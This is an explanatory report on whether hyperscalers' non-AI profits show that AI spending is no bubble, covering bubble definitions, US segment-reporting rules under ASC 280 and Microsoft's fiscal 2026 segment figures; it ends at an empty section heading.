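# Big Tech's non-AI growth and the AI bubble question: what segment reporting can and cannot show

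## The argument, and what would count as a bubble

Since 2022 a handful of American technology companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips for artificial intelligence (AI). Investors, economists and central bankers disagree about whether this is a bubble, which usually means a boom that later profits will not justify. One common argument against worrying is that the companies spending the most also sell advertising, groceries and office software. Those businesses make a lot of money and are still growing, so, on this view, the AI spending is financially sound.

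Most of the spending comes from hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres and rent out the computing power or use it themselves. The main ones are Microsoft, Alphabet (the owner of Google), Amazon, Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) and Oracle. AI labs, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), are companies whose main business is building the most advanced AI models. Labs buy enormous amounts of computing power from hyperscalers, and some hyperscalers own shares in labs.

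Checking the claim about other businesses requires the company accounts. Companies listed in the United States file an audited annual report, the 10-K, and unaudited quarterly reports, the 10-Qs, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. In these filings, a large company splits its results into segments, which are parts of the company that the chief executive manages separately. Accounting rules therefore require the company to report revenue and profit for each segment.

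Meta has two segments. In the third quarter of 2025, Family of Apps took in $50.8 billion and Reality Labs, which makes headsets and smart glasses, took in $470 million, finance chief Susan Li reported on Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). People who defend the spending would count Family of Apps as a non-AI segment, meaning one whose main products the company does not sell as AI or cloud computing. Their label is loose. On the same call, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg attributed the strength of Meta's advertising largely to better AI ranking systems.

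### The argument in steps

The argument runs as follows.

1. Hyperscalers earn large and growing profits from businesses other than AI.
2. Those profits pay for most of the investment in AI.
3. Therefore the investment in AI is sound, and there is no bubble.

The two premises are factual claims that can be at least partly tested against company accounts. But the conclusion follows only with a further premise, that an investment is sound whenever the investor can pay for it out of other income. That is false as a general rule. A dentist with a thriving practice may put her savings into a restaurant and lose them all, and her income from dentistry doesn't show whether the restaurant is a good investment.

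Few people assert all three steps together, but Jeff Buchbinder, chief equity strategist at the brokerage LPL Financial, came close in October 2025. *AI isn't in a bubble* (Edwards, 2025) quoted him on what he saw as the key difference from the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. He said hyperscalers had mostly paid for their capital expenditure with "strong internal cash flows", rather than with AI revenue alone or by issuing debt or shares. (Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, which a company charges against profit over several years as depreciation.) Dot-com spending, by contrast, had relied on suppliers lending their customers the money to buy.

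Two analysts at the bank ING, Jan Frederik Slijkerman and Timothy Rahill, made the same observation about cash flow but drew a narrower conclusion. In the note that Edwards quoted, they were less worried about supply outrunning demand "from a debtholder perspective". That qualification matters because a lender wants interest and principal, and does not much care whether the data centres earn anything so long as earnings from another part of the company can cover the payments.

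The best-known version comes from Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve. Asked in October 2025 about lessons from the 1990s, he answered that "the companies so highly valued actually have earnings", whereas the dot-coms "were ideas rather than companies", according to MNI's *Rough Transcript of Powell’s Press Conference on Oct. 29, 2025* (2025). Roytburg (2025) reported the remark as *Powell says that, unlike the dotcom boom, AI spending isn’t a bubble*, a headline that goes beyond anything in the transcript. Powell called the dot-com era a clear bubble and the present "a different thing". Earlier in the same press conference, he said of AI investments, "I don't know how those investments will work out".

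Powell also did not say where the earnings came from, and he declined to name companies. The source matters because only earnings that would continue without the AI boom support the argument. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, gets its earnings from the boom. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites figures showing that data centres supplied $75.2 billion of Nvidia's $81.6 billion revenue in the first quarter of its fiscal year 2027. If hyperscalers stopped building, Nvidia's earnings would shrink, but Microsoft's income from office software probably would not.

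Peter Oppenheimer, chief global equity strategist at Goldman Sachs, gave a more careful defence in *Why Global Stocks Are Not Yet in a Bubble* (2025). He argued that established firms lead the AI sector, that most of them finance their projects internally, and that their share prices have so far followed real growth in profits. Goldman's researchers accepted both premises but conceded in the same article that the surge in capital expenditure "may not generate proportional returns".

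Gil Luria, head of technology research at the financial firm D.A. Davidson, offered a better link between the premises and the conclusion. *Is It a Bubble?* (Marks, 2025) quotes him as calling the investments of Microsoft, Amazon and Google sound because these companies "have all the customers" as well as the cash. Having customers is at least some evidence about demand, but it doesn't show how much they will pay for AI or for how long.

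### Doubts about the premises

Howard Marks, co-founder of the investment firm Oaktree, agreed that hyperscalers have "very strong non-AI businesses", but added that the race to build was pushing some of them into debt. Savita Subramanian, a strategist at Bank of America, wrote that capital expenditure funded from operating cash flow "is running out", in a note that Fortune (2025) covered in early December. Oracle never fitted the argument well. Later that month, Fortune (2025) reported that Bank of America expected Oracle's free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) to stay negative until 2029.

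Events in 2026 have weakened the claim that other businesses pay for most of the build-out. The ING analysts had expected the five largest spenders to invest more than $400 billion in total that year. By late October, Amazon alone expected to spend about $220 billion and Microsoft about $170 billion, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Amazon's free cash flow had fallen from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over the preceding year. In July, Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026) noted that Alphabet had recorded its first quarter of negative free cash flow since it went public in 2004.

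The claim that profits are growing elsewhere has held up better, though growth in those businesses no longer keeps pace with the spending. Chittum reports that Google's search revenue grew 19% in the first quarter of 2026, 17% in the second and 12% in the third. Amazon's advertising revenue also grew 12% in the third quarter, less than analysts had expected.

Albergotti was still making the argument in October 2026. In *Why the AI bubble fears are overblown* (2026), he acknowledged rising fear about debt but predicted that money would not be what derails AI.

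### Survival and return

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the conclusion that the companies would survive a loss on AI with the conclusion that AI investment will not lose money.

Suppose a company earns $100 billion a year from advertising and spends $60 billion of it on data centres, which bring in $40 billion after running costs over their working lives. Because of its advertising profits, the company misses no payments, lays nobody off and perhaps reports another record year. But those profits don't change the return on the data centres, which lose $20 billion, and more once shareholders count what the money could have earned elsewhere.

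The more careful advocates claim only that Big Tech would survive a slowdown in AI growth. Andy Wu of Harvard Business School, interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Should U.S. be worried about AI bubble?* (2025), said that Amazon, Microsoft and Google might then make less from cloud computing than they would like, but "would not end up in financial distress" because they have plenty of customers without AI. This conclusion does not cover the whole industry. Wu thought the danger lay with the labs and with the neoclouds, smaller firms that specialise in renting out AI chips, because both depend on AI growing at a particular speed.

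Zuckerberg made a version of this argument to analysts on Meta's October 2025 call. If Meta overbuilt, he said, it could use the spare computing power to improve recommendations and advertising, or sell it to outsiders. In the "very worst case" there would be "some loss and depreciation" while Meta grew into the capacity. This is reassuring about Meta's survival, but the return on the investment depends on how long the equipment stays useful. A building is still usable if demand arrives two years late, but idle chips lose value as newer ones come out. Marks asks whether today's chips will last long enough to repay the debt that financed them.

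Whether hyperscalers could survive a loss still matters, because lenders and the wider economy suffer far more when large companies default than when their shareholders earn a poor return. But their ability to absorb a loss does not show that they will avoid one. Ample income can even make a loss more likely, because it lets a company continue a bad project for longer.

### Three meanings of "bubble"

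The word "bubble" can mean different things. Marks distinguishes a bubble in companies' behavior from one in investors' behavior, and says he is unable to judge the companies. It helps to add a third kind, a bubble in financing, because each kind calls for different evidence.

A **price bubble** exists when share prices exceed the value of the companies' future profits. To show one, an analyst must forecast those profits, discount them for time and risk, and compare the result with the market price. A steep price rise is not enough evidence, since the companies' prospects may have improved just as much. Profits outside AI belong in the forecast because shareholders have a claim on them, but they count only once, and the market price already includes them. Shares can therefore be overpriced even when the business is growing at a healthy rate. In October 2026, Alphabet lost about $500 billion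 of market value in a day after its results fell short of forecasts, with search growing 12% where analysts had expected 15%.

**An investment bubble** exists when companies build data centres that will not earn their cost of capital, the return that lenders and shareholders could get elsewhere at similar risk. The relevant evidence is revenue from AI, the cost of running the equipment, how fully customers use it and how many years it lasts. Grocery sales are irrelevant, and advertising revenue counts only to the extent that AI increases it.

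The investor Paul Kedrosky pressed this point in a story by Michigan Public (2025). Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were about to spend some $400 billion on AI in 2025, and by the story's calculation every iPhone user on earth would have to pay more than $250 to cover it. "That's not going to happen," Kedrosky said. The calculation is crude, because it compares a single year's spending on long-lived assets with a single payment and leaves out business customers. But it concerns the revenue from AI, which the argument from other businesses does not address. Railways and fibre-optic cable were useful, yet many of the people who paid for them lost their money, so the usefulness of AI does not answer Kedrosky's point either.

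**A financing bubble** exists when borrowers or customers can pay their bills only as long as new money keeps arriving. Wu distinguishes a destructive bubble from a passing craze by the amount of borrowing and risk involved. To identify a financing bubble, an analyst would need to know who owes what to whom, when the payments are due, and whether the customers at the end of the chain earn enough to pay. Circular financing, in which a supplier funds its own customer, makes it especially hard to tell whether those customers earn enough.

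Strong non-AI profits are most persuasive as evidence against a financing bubble among the hyperscalers, but these companies' published balance sheets do not show all their obligations. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the rating agency Moody's estimated the five hyperscalers' commitments at $969 billion, including $662 billion for data-centre leases that had not yet started. Accounting rules can keep such leases off the balance sheet until they begin.

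The three bubbles can occur separately. A company that pays cash for data centres nobody needs has made a bad investment, but its financing is not fragile. A sound data centre can still fail if its owner took out a five-year loan that customer revenue would take eight years to repay. In much of the public debate, one side denies a financing bubble while the other asserts an investment bubble, and both may be right.

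### A proposed test

In May 2026, Qianan Wang and Zen Chen listed six definitions of a bubble. Three concern prices: a price above discounted cash flows, a "rational" bubble that investors knowingly hold in the hope of reselling, and a "behavioural" bubble caused by overconfidence. The fourth, which they take from the economists Hyman Minsky and Charles Kindleberger, concerns credit. The fifth identifies bubbles by statistical patterns in prices, and the sixth allows for a bubble in one part of a market but not in another. None of the six is specifically an investment bubble, which Wang and Chen include later as one of their tests.

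Wang and Chen start from the equation *P* = *F* + *B*, where *P* is the market price, *F* the value that future cash flows justify and *B* the bubble. Nobody can observe *F*, so an analyst has to estimate it. They define "residual exuberance" as log *P* minus the log of the estimated *F*. A share that trades at exactly its estimated value scores zero, and one at twice that value scores about 0.69. A high score may mean there is a bubble, or that the analyst has underestimated growth, so Wang and Chen refuse to rely on any single measure.

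They propose five lines of evidence instead:

- how much each company's business depends on AI, as opposed to its marketing
- estimates of fundamental value under several scenarios, from rapid adoption to overbuilding
- statistical tests for explosive prices
- measures of hype, such as news volume, together with new share issues and funding rounds
- whether the infrastructure can pay for itself, by a payback condition that sets AI revenue against depreciation, running costs and the cost of capital

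One family of price tests, SADF and GSADF, regresses the change in a price on its previous level. A positive coefficient means that the price rises faster the higher it is, and repeating the regression over many time windows lets an analyst date the start and end of such an episode. Another method, the log-periodic power law, fits a curve that rises faster than exponentially towards a critical date, with swings that get closer together. Wang and Chen acknowledge that both methods share a weakness, because profits in a young industry may themselves be growing explosively.

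The combined evidence would place each layer of the AI industry in one of four classes. "Buildout" means heavy investment with plausible cash flow to support it. "Boom" means fast growth with high uncertainty but improving fundamentals. "Bubble risk" means that prices are outrunning fundamentals and evidence of payback is weak. A "fragile bubble" meets those same conditions and also has worsening economics and depends on outside financing.

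Wang and Chen specified the data, hypotheses and regressions for these tests but left others to run them. Their verdict, "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics", is a judgement based on published evidence, not a statistical finding. They see bubble-like features in highly valued private AI labs, in application companies with thin profits and in speculative data-centre projects. They think the largest public infrastructure companies have substantial support from actual revenue and high margins.

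Cloud platforms sit in between. Wang and Chen credit hyperscalers with large balance sheets and lasting customer relationships, the same strengths on which Buchbinder and Oppenheimer base their argument. But they also point out that some of the spending is defensive, meant to avoid losing customers to rivals, and can destroy value if the new capacity earns little. Their preferred measure is the risk-adjusted return on the capital a company has put into AI. Analysts need a separate figure for AI revenue to calculate it, and Wang and Chen note that public companies often do not disclose one.

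## How the rules decide what a segment is and what it must show

US accounting rules require a company to report on the parts of its business that its top management tracks, rather than on a fixed list of businesses, so companies can leave AI revenue out of their filings. The rules are in ASC 280, the chapter on segments in the code of the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that sets accounting standards for American companies. They date from 1997, and PwC notes that FASB made very few changes to them before 2023.

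FASB calls this the "management approach". *Segment reporting* (2026), a guide to the standard by the accounting firm EY, says it is meant to let investors see a company "through the eyes of management". The approach costs companies little, since they already produce the figures for their own use, and it gives investors the numbers managers act on. But it makes companies harder to compare, because two with identical businesses can report different segments if they organise themselves differently.

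### From the chief executive's reports to a segment

A company first identifies its chief operating decision maker, the person or group who judges how each part of the business is doing and decides what resources it gets. The term refers to a function rather than a job title. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026) identifies the chief executive as its decision maker, but at other companies it may be a committee.

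The company then looks for its operating segments. A part of the company is an operating segment if it meets three conditions:

- It does business from which it may earn revenue and incur expenses.
- The decision maker regularly reviews its results in order to assess it and allocate resources.
- Separate financial information about it is available.

A segment need not have earned revenue yet, and its revenue may come entirely from other parts of the same company. EY thinks a division that only does research and development might qualify in some circumstances. A department with no revenue, or only incidental revenue, normally does not. An in-house AI laboratory could therefore qualify or not, depending on how the company runs it.

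The condition about regular review matters most for AI. A chief executive might receive a monthly figure for AI revenue across all products but none for AI profit. In EY's view, revenue alone is generally not enough to make something an operating segment, because nobody can judge a business or decide its budget without knowing its costs. So a company could announce tens of billions of dollars in AI revenue on an earnings call and still have no AI segment.

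SEC staff may check a company's claim that its chief executive never looks at a business. They may ask to see the reports the chief executive receives, and they also consider who reports to whom, how the company sets budgets and what determines managers' bonuses. EY has seen them compare earnings calls and company websites with the segment note and ask for an explanation where the two seem inconsistent. ASC 280 also does not allow a company to withhold figures because they would help competitors. FASB considered such an exemption but rejected it because it feared companies would overuse it.

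These checks are effective against a company that has the figures and conceals them, but much less so against one that treats AI as part of several products and so never prepares a profit statement for it.

A stake in another company can also be an operating segment, even if the investor does not control that company. This may apply to a stake accounted for under the equity method, in which an investor with significant influence over a company records its share of that company's profit or loss. Here too, the decision maker must regularly review the results, for instance to decide whether to keep the stake. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, but that investment is not one of its three reported segments.

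### Merging segments and testing their size

A company may merge operating segments only if they have similar economic prospects and are alike in their products, production processes, types of customer, methods of distribution and, where it applies, regulation. FASB set no numerical limit for economic similarity. EY suggests that a relative difference of more than 10% in profit margins calls for stronger evidence that the segments are similar. Margins of 30% and 33%, for example, differ by 10%, because the three-point gap is a tenth of 30. SEC staff have called the conditions for merging "a high hurdle", and they presume that investors prefer more detail.

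After any merging, a company must report an operating segment separately if it passes at least one of these tests:

- **Revenue:** its revenue, including sales to other parts of the company, is at least 10% of the combined revenue of all operating segments.
- **Profit or loss:** its profit or loss is at least 10% of the combined profits of the profitable segments or the combined losses of the loss-making ones, whichever total is larger.
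- **Assets:** its assets are at least 10% of the combined assets of all operating segments. If the decision maker receives no figures for segment assets, the company skips this test.

EY gives an example of the profit test. A company's profitable segments earn $8.8 million between them and its loss-making segments lose $4.8 million, so the threshold is 10% of $8.8 million, or $880,000. A segment with a loss of $800,000 is below the threshold and need not be reported. But if the company merges a segment that earned $900,000 with one that lost $4 million, combined profits drop to $7.9 million and the threshold to $790,000. The company must then report the segment that lost $800,000, even though that segment wasn't part of the merger.

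Microsoft's More Personal Computing segment, which includes Windows, Xbox and search advertising, earned 9.3% of the company's operating income in the fiscal year to June 2026. That is too little to pass the profit test, but the segment qualifies because it brought in 16.3% of revenue and needs to pass only one test. Meta's Reality Labs qualifies through its losses. In the third quarter of 2025, it brought in less than 1% of the company's revenue but lost about $4.4 billion, well over a tenth of the roughly $25 billion that Family of Apps earned. Companies may also report a business separately even if it fails every test.

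A large business can lack a reported segment of its own. At Microsoft, the revenue threshold for separate reporting is about $33 billion, which an AI business with $40 billion of revenue would exceed. But the size tests apply only to operating segments, so the business's size would make no difference if the chief executive did not review it separately.

Finally, the reported segments must together account for at least 75% of the company's revenue from outside customers. If they don't, the company adds smaller segments until they do, and it has some choice about which. In another of EY's examples, two segments bring in 67% of revenue, so the company can reach 75% by adding either a segment with 9% or one with 8%. The remaining businesses go into an "all other" category. The company must describe that category's sources of revenue but need not give figures for each business.

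### What a company must show for each segment

Much of what a company discloses about a segment depends on the information its decision maker uses or receives. The table compares the main requirements, as EY describes them, with what Microsoft disclosed for fiscal 2026.

| Item | When the company must disclose it by segment | Microsoft's segment note |
|---|---|---|
| Profit or loss | Always, by a measure the decision maker uses | Operating income |
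| Significant expenses | If the decision maker regularly receives them and they count towards segment profit | Cost of revenue and operating expenses |
| Depreciation | If it counts towards segment profit or the decision maker regularly receives it | No figures, because Microsoft considers it impracticable to separate them |
| Assets | If the decision maker receives them | No figures, because Microsoft does not allocate assets to segments |
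| Capital expenditure | If it is part of the asset information that the decision maker reviews or regularly receives | No figures |
| Cash flow | Never | No figures |

These gaps matter for the argument that other businesses pay for AI, which is about cash, because a segment's operating income is not cash. Operating income is measured before tax and counts capital expenditure only gradually, as depreciation. An analyst who wants the free cash flow of Microsoft's office software must estimate it. Without asset figures, the analyst also cannot calculate a precise return on capital, the measure Wang and Chen preferred, for any segment, let alone for AI.

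Segment profits are hard to compare between companies because FASB did not define segment profit. One company may use operating income and another may use earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, which makes a business with many data centres look more profitable because it leaves out depreciation. Segment figures need not follow the accounting principles used in the rest of the financial statements. But the company must reconcile the segments' combined profit with its overall profit before tax, so readers can see what the segment figures leave out.

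FASB added the requirement to disclose significant segment expenses in 2023, in an amendment called ASU 2023-07. Investors had often asked for this information, according to Posner's *FASB issues final ASU requiring enhanced disclosure of segment expenses* (2023). The amendment took effect for fiscal years beginning after December 15, 2023, according to RSM's *FASB issues final standard on segment reporting disclosures* (2023), and companies also had to apply it to earlier years unless that was impracticable. Microsoft's first annual report under the new rule was therefore for fiscal 2025.

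A company must disclose a significant segment expense even if its chief executive receives only ratios or other figures from which it can easily be calculated. For example, if the chief executive sees that a segment has revenue of $100 million and a gross margin of $60 million, its cost of sales is $40 million, and the company must disclose that cost if it is significant. The company then reports as "other segment items" whatever is left after subtracting the listed expenses and profit from revenue, and describes what those items contain.

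Microsoft's figures give an idea of what investors gained from seeing segment expenses. In fiscal 2026, revenue in its Intelligent Cloud segment rose 30% to $137.8 billion, while the cost of that revenue rose 44% to $57.9 billion. The segment's gross margin fell from 62% of revenue to 58%. Operating income still grew 28%, so a reader who saw only revenue and profit could easily have missed that decline. But the expense table does not separate AI computing from other cloud costs. FASB did not prescribe expense categories, and Microsoft would have to disclose a segment's AI computing costs only if they were significant and the chief executive regularly received the figure or could easily work it out.

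### Dividing shared costs

Segments often share costs, and for AI these can be very large. ASC 280 requires only that a company divide them on a "reasonable" basis and does not list acceptable methods. EY gives the example of pension expense, which a company might divide by the number of employees in each segment or by their salaries. Both methods may be reasonable, but they can produce very different results.

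A segment's reported profit also depends on how the company divides shared AI costs. Suppose a company spends $12 billion on training a model that both its office software and its cloud customers use. Office software has a gross margin of $90 billion and cloud $30 billion, but cloud customers account for three quarters of the model's use. If the company divides the cost by gross margin, office software bears $9 billion of it. If it divides the cost by use, office software bears $3 billion. The choice of method alone changes the reported profit of the supposedly non-AI segment by $6 billion. Microsoft generally uses relative gross margin to divide the operating expenses on AI infrastructure and training that benefit several segments.

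Changes in how a company reports its segments can also distort growth figures. When a company reorganises its segments, it must normally restate earlier years on the new basis, so an analyst should take both years' figures from the latest filing. When a company keeps its segments but changes how it divides costs between them, it must disclose the change and its effect on segment profit. Restating earlier years is preferable in that case but not required.

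### Evidence on how companies use their discretion

Research suggests that the management approach improved disclosure but did not remove the incentive to hide information. In *The Impact of SFAS No. 131 on Information and Monitoring*, Berger and Hann (2003) studied companies that switched to this approach in the late 1990s, when the standard was called SFAS 131. Because these companies restated the last year they had reported under the old rules, Berger and Hann could compare two sets of segments for the same company and year. Companies reported more segments and more detail under the new rules, and some revealed that they were more diversified than investors had been able to tell. The new information affected the companies' market value, although analysts had already known part of it.

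Bens, Berger and Monahan (2011), in *Discretionary Disclosure in Financial Reporting*, used confidential US Census Bureau data on individual plants to examine what companies still withheld. They grouped each company's plants by industry and checked whether each group appeared in the published accounts as its own segment or as part of a larger one. Companies were more likely to fold a business into a larger segment when separate figures might have helped competitors. Among companies with several segments, they were also more likely to do so when separate figures might have exposed conflicts between managers and shareholders.

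*Valuation-Driven Profit Transfer Among Corporate Segments* (You, 2014) presents evidence that diversified companies shift reported profit towards segments in industries that investors value more highly. *Classification Shifting Using the "Corporate/Other" Segment* (Lail, Thomas and Winter, 2014) reports signs that managers move expenses out of their main segments and into the leftover corporate category. Either practice changes how profitable a segment looks without changing the company's total profit.

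All this research predates the AI boom and is not evidence that any hyperscaler has manipulated its segments. A factory is also easier to assign to one industry than a data centre that serves search, advertising and outside customers. But investors now prize growth in AI and cloud computing, which gives companies a motive to make those businesses look good, so the direction of any bias in segment profit is worth checking. Revenue from outside customers is harder to shift between segments, though companies still have to divide the price when one contract covers products from several segments.

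### Products, countries and the missing AI line

ASC 280 also requires some disclosures about the company as a whole, whether or not the chief executive uses them, but only in annual reports. The company must report its revenue from each product or service, or each group of similar ones, using the same accounting principles as for its total revenue.

FASB did not define "similar", and the wider a company's range, the broader its groups can be. A conglomerate that makes household goods, runs banks and builds houses might treat all its household goods as one group, whereas a company that sells only furniture and rugs might have to separate the two. Microsoft divides its revenue into nine named groups and a small remainder. None of the groups is AI, and revenue from its AI products is counted in several of them, including cloud services and office software.

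No accounting rule requires a separate line for AI, because the segment reporting standard does not name any particular technology. Such a rule would also be hard to write. If a company adds an AI assistant to an office subscription and raises the price, the rule would have to define AI revenue as the whole subscription, the price increase or some share based on use. Advertising is harder still, since customers pay for the advertisement and not for the AI used to place it. Companies may publish an AI figure voluntarily, but without a common definition these figures may not measure the same thing.

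Companies must also report revenue and long-lived assets by country, with separate figures for any material foreign country. Microsoft's long-lived assets grew from $301 billion in June 2024 to $476 billion in June 2026, and its companies based in the United States controlled 63% of the 2026 total. Investors can therefore see the expansion by country but not which segments use the assets.

### When a customer is large enough to disclose

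The last of these disclosures concerns dependence on a few buyers. If one customer provides 10% or more of a company's revenue, the company must disclose that fact, the amount and the segments that report the revenue. It doesn't have to name the customer or show how much of that revenue each segment received. Customers under common control count as one, so in EY's example, a parent company whose two subsidiaries account for 6% and 7% of a supplier's sales is a single 13% customer.

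OpenAI provides a useful test. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from it in fiscal 2026, a figure that became public through separate rules on related parties, meaning people or companies with especially close ties to the one reporting. Microsoft's total revenue was $331.8 billion:

- OpenAI's share of company revenue: 24.1 ÷ 331.8 = 7.3%
- the threshold for disclosure: 10% of 331.8 = $33.2 billion
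- the same sum compared with Intelligent Cloud revenue: 24.1 ÷ 137.8 = 17.5%

OpenAI fell about $9 billion short of the threshold, so Microsoft could correctly report in its segment note that no customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue. Some of OpenAI's payments may belong to other segments, so the 17.5% is a comparison of size and not necessarily OpenAI's share of cloud revenue. It still suggests how much the cloud business could depend on a single buyer without triggering the rule.

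Sales of office software, Windows and Xbox games increase total revenue, which reduces OpenAI's share of it. The larger a company's other businesses are, the more one AI customer can spend before the company has to disclose it. The same $24.1 billion would reach the threshold at any company with revenue of $241 billion or less. Two unrelated AI labs could also supply 9% of revenue each, or 18% together, without the company having to disclose either.

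In *Risk Disclosure Lessons For AI Cos. From Dot-Com Era*, Connor, Huffman and Zhou (2026) of the Brattle Group, an economics consultancy, consider this limited visibility a serious problem. They point out that several large public companies' growth now depends on a few private ones, above all OpenAI, whose finances investors cannot fully examine. They also warn that a company may comply with the technical rules and still face legal trouble, which makes the 10% test a minimum. After the telecom company Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, the SEC alleged that it had not adequately disclosed how far its results depended on reciprocal deals with other carriers. In early 2026 investors brought at least two lawsuits against Oracle over its AI disclosures, and one complaint raised its growing reliance on revenue from OpenAI.

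### The coming breakdown of expenses

Another amendment, ASU 2024-03, which FASB issued in November 2024, will soon give investors more detail about costs. According to Deloitte's *FASB Issues Final Standard on Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses (DISE)*, it leaves the lines on the income statement unchanged but requires companies to disclose in a note how much of certain lines consists of inventory purchases, employee compensation, depreciation, amortisation of intangible assets, and a similar charge for oil and gas producers. The breakdown excludes a company's share of profits or losses from equity-method investments, so it will not explain losses a hyperscaler records on such a stake in an AI lab.

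Depreciation is the most important expense category to track for AI. Microsoft reported $106.4 billion in cost of revenue for fiscal 2026, and a breakdown would show how much of that was depreciation rather than staff or goods for resale. If depreciation rose much faster than revenue for several years, investors would have better evidence that the build-out was reducing profits. They would still have to estimate AI's share, because ordinary cloud servers and offices depreciate too.

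Annual reports must include the new note for fiscal years beginning after December 15, 2026, and quarterly reports for fiscal years beginning after December 15, 2027, according to KPMG's *Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses (DISE)* (2025). Companies that use the calendar year will therefore publish their first annual breakdown in early 2028. Microsoft, whose fiscal year starts in July, can wait until the summer of 2028 unless it adopts the rule early. It will have to break down expenses only for the company as a whole, so the note will not show how much depreciation belongs to office software and how much to the cloud.

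## Where AI revenue and AI costs sit in each company's segments

None of the five main hyperscalers reports AI as a segment. They sell it through segments designed around other businesses, and each accounts for the costs of models and data centres differently.

| Company | Segments | Where AI brings in revenue | Where the company charges AI costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Productivity and Business Processes; Intelligent Cloud; More Personal Computing | All three | Running costs mostly in the segment that sells the service; shared infrastructure and training across all three |
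| Alphabet | Google Services; Google Cloud; Other Bets | Cloud directly; Services through advertising and subscriptions | Data centres by use, headcount or revenue; general model research outside the segments |
| Amazon | North America; International; Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Mainly AWS; the other two through shopping and advertising | Most computing infrastructure in AWS; most other technology costs in North America |
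| Meta | Family of Apps; Reality Labs | Family of Apps through advertising; Reality Labs through smart glasses | Mainly Family of Apps |
| Oracle (fiscal 2025) | Cloud and licence; hardware; services | Mainly cloud and licence | Data centres in cloud and licence; research outside the segments |

### Microsoft's AI products

Microsoft's Productivity and Business Processes segment includes Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant that companies add to their office subscriptions. A defender of the spending would most naturally call this segment non-AI, because it also contains Office software, LinkedIn, and Dynamics, a set of programs for accounting and customer records.

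Microsoft's Intelligent Cloud segment includes Azure, where customers rent computing power and use AI models. It also includes support contracts, software that customers run on their own servers, and GitHub, where programmers store and share code. The More Personal Computing segment also includes some AI because Microsoft groups its consumer Copilot with Bing under search advertising.

Microsoft generally charges costs directly to the segment that incurs them. The office segment's cost of revenue rose 12% in fiscal 2026, which Microsoft attributes to AI infrastructure for Copilot. It gives a similar reason for the much steeper rise at Intelligent Cloud. However, Microsoft spreads much of its research spending across the company. It attributes part of the rise in operating expenses in all three segments to spending on computing power, AI specialists and data for the whole range of products.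 The segment that sells Windows and Xbox games therefore bears some of the cost of AI research.

### Microsoft's growth in fiscal 2026

The table shows how much each segment added to Microsoft's revenue and operating income in the year to June 2026.

| Segment | Added revenue | Share of revenue growth | Added operating income | Share of income growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity and Business Processes | $19.2 billion | 38% | $14.1 billion | 53% |
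| Intelligent Cloud | $31.5 billion | 63% | $12.4 billion | 46% |
| More Personal Computing | –$0.6 billion | –1% | $0.2 billion | 1% |
| **Microsoft** | **$50.1 billion** | **100%** | **$26.7 billion** | **100%** |

Most of the extra revenue came from Intelligent Cloud, but more of the extra operating income came from the office software segment. For each additional dollar of revenue, operating income rose by about 74 cents in the office software segment and 39 cents in Intelligent Cloud.

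Part of the office segment's growth came from AI, so these figures don't show that Microsoft's profits grow mainly for reasons unrelated to AI. Revenue from commercial Microsoft 365 cloud subscriptions rose 17% while the number of paid users rose 6%, so revenue per user rose about 10% (1.17 ÷ 1.06 = 1.10). Microsoft credits the increase to Copilot and to E5, one of its premium office plans, but does not say how much came from each.

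By a rough estimate, Copilot's revenue is substantial relative to the segment's growth. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that Microsoft 365 Copilot had passed 30 million paid seats. At the original list price of $30 a month, 30 million seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year, or about 8% of the segment's revenue. Actual revenue in fiscal 2026 was probably well below that, because large customers negotiate discounts and many bought their seats partway through the year. Even half that amount would be equal to about 28% of the segment's $19.2 billion revenue growth.

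Consumer subscriptions are harder to classify. In January 2025 Microsoft added Copilot to its main consumer plans in the United States and raised their price by $3 a month. In fiscal 2026, consumer cloud revenue grew 28% while the number of subscribers grew 7%, so revenue per subscriber rose by about a fifth. An analyst could count the price increase as AI revenue or as ordinary pricing power, and the accounts are consistent with either view, since many subscribers might have paid more for Word and photo storage without Copilot.

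Much of Microsoft's Intelligent Cloud segment is not AI. Azure brought in more than $100 billion of the segment's $137.8 billion in revenue in fiscal 2026, but it rents out storage, databases and ordinary computing as well as AI services. Revenue from Azure and related cloud services grew 41%, while revenue from software for customers' own servers grew 1%. Nearly all of the segment's growth therefore came from Azure, though Microsoft attributes that growth to demand "across the platform" and not to AI alone.

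### How shared AI costs affect the comparison

Microsoft's profit figures also depend on its practice of dividing shared AI costs by gross margin (revenue minus cost of revenue). The fiscal 2026 figures give these proportions:

- **Productivity and Business Processes:** $115.0 billion ÷ $225.5 billion = 51%
- **Intelligent Cloud:** $79.9 billion ÷ $225.5 billion = 35%
- **More Personal Computing:** $30.6 billion ÷ $225.5 billion = 14%

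Microsoft does not publish the total it divides this way. If it were $10 billion, applying the formula strictly would assign about $5.1 billion to office software and $3.5 billion to the cloud. If only cloud customers benefited, assigning the full $10 billion to Intelligent Cloud would cut its operating income from $57.0 billion to $50.5 billion and its operating margin from 41% to 37%. Office software would in turn look more profitable.

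The way shared costs are allocated affects profit growth less than the level of profit, because only the increase in those costs matters for growth. But the gap between the two segments is small enough for the allocation to matter. Microsoft's total research and development spending rose by $3.1 billion in fiscal 2026. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the whole increase was shared AI cost. Charging it all to Intelligent Cloud would raise the office segment's share of profit growth from 53% to about 59%. Charging it all to the office segment would lower that share to about 47%, putting Intelligent Cloud ahead with about 50%. The real increase in shared AI costs was probably smaller, since research and development spending also includes other projects and a write-down at Xbox.

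Allocating AI training costs by gross margin can also reduce a segment's share of those costs when it uses AI more heavily. Spending more on running AI services raises the segment's cost of revenue and, other things being equal, lowers the gross margin that determines its share.

### What Microsoft moved in August 2024

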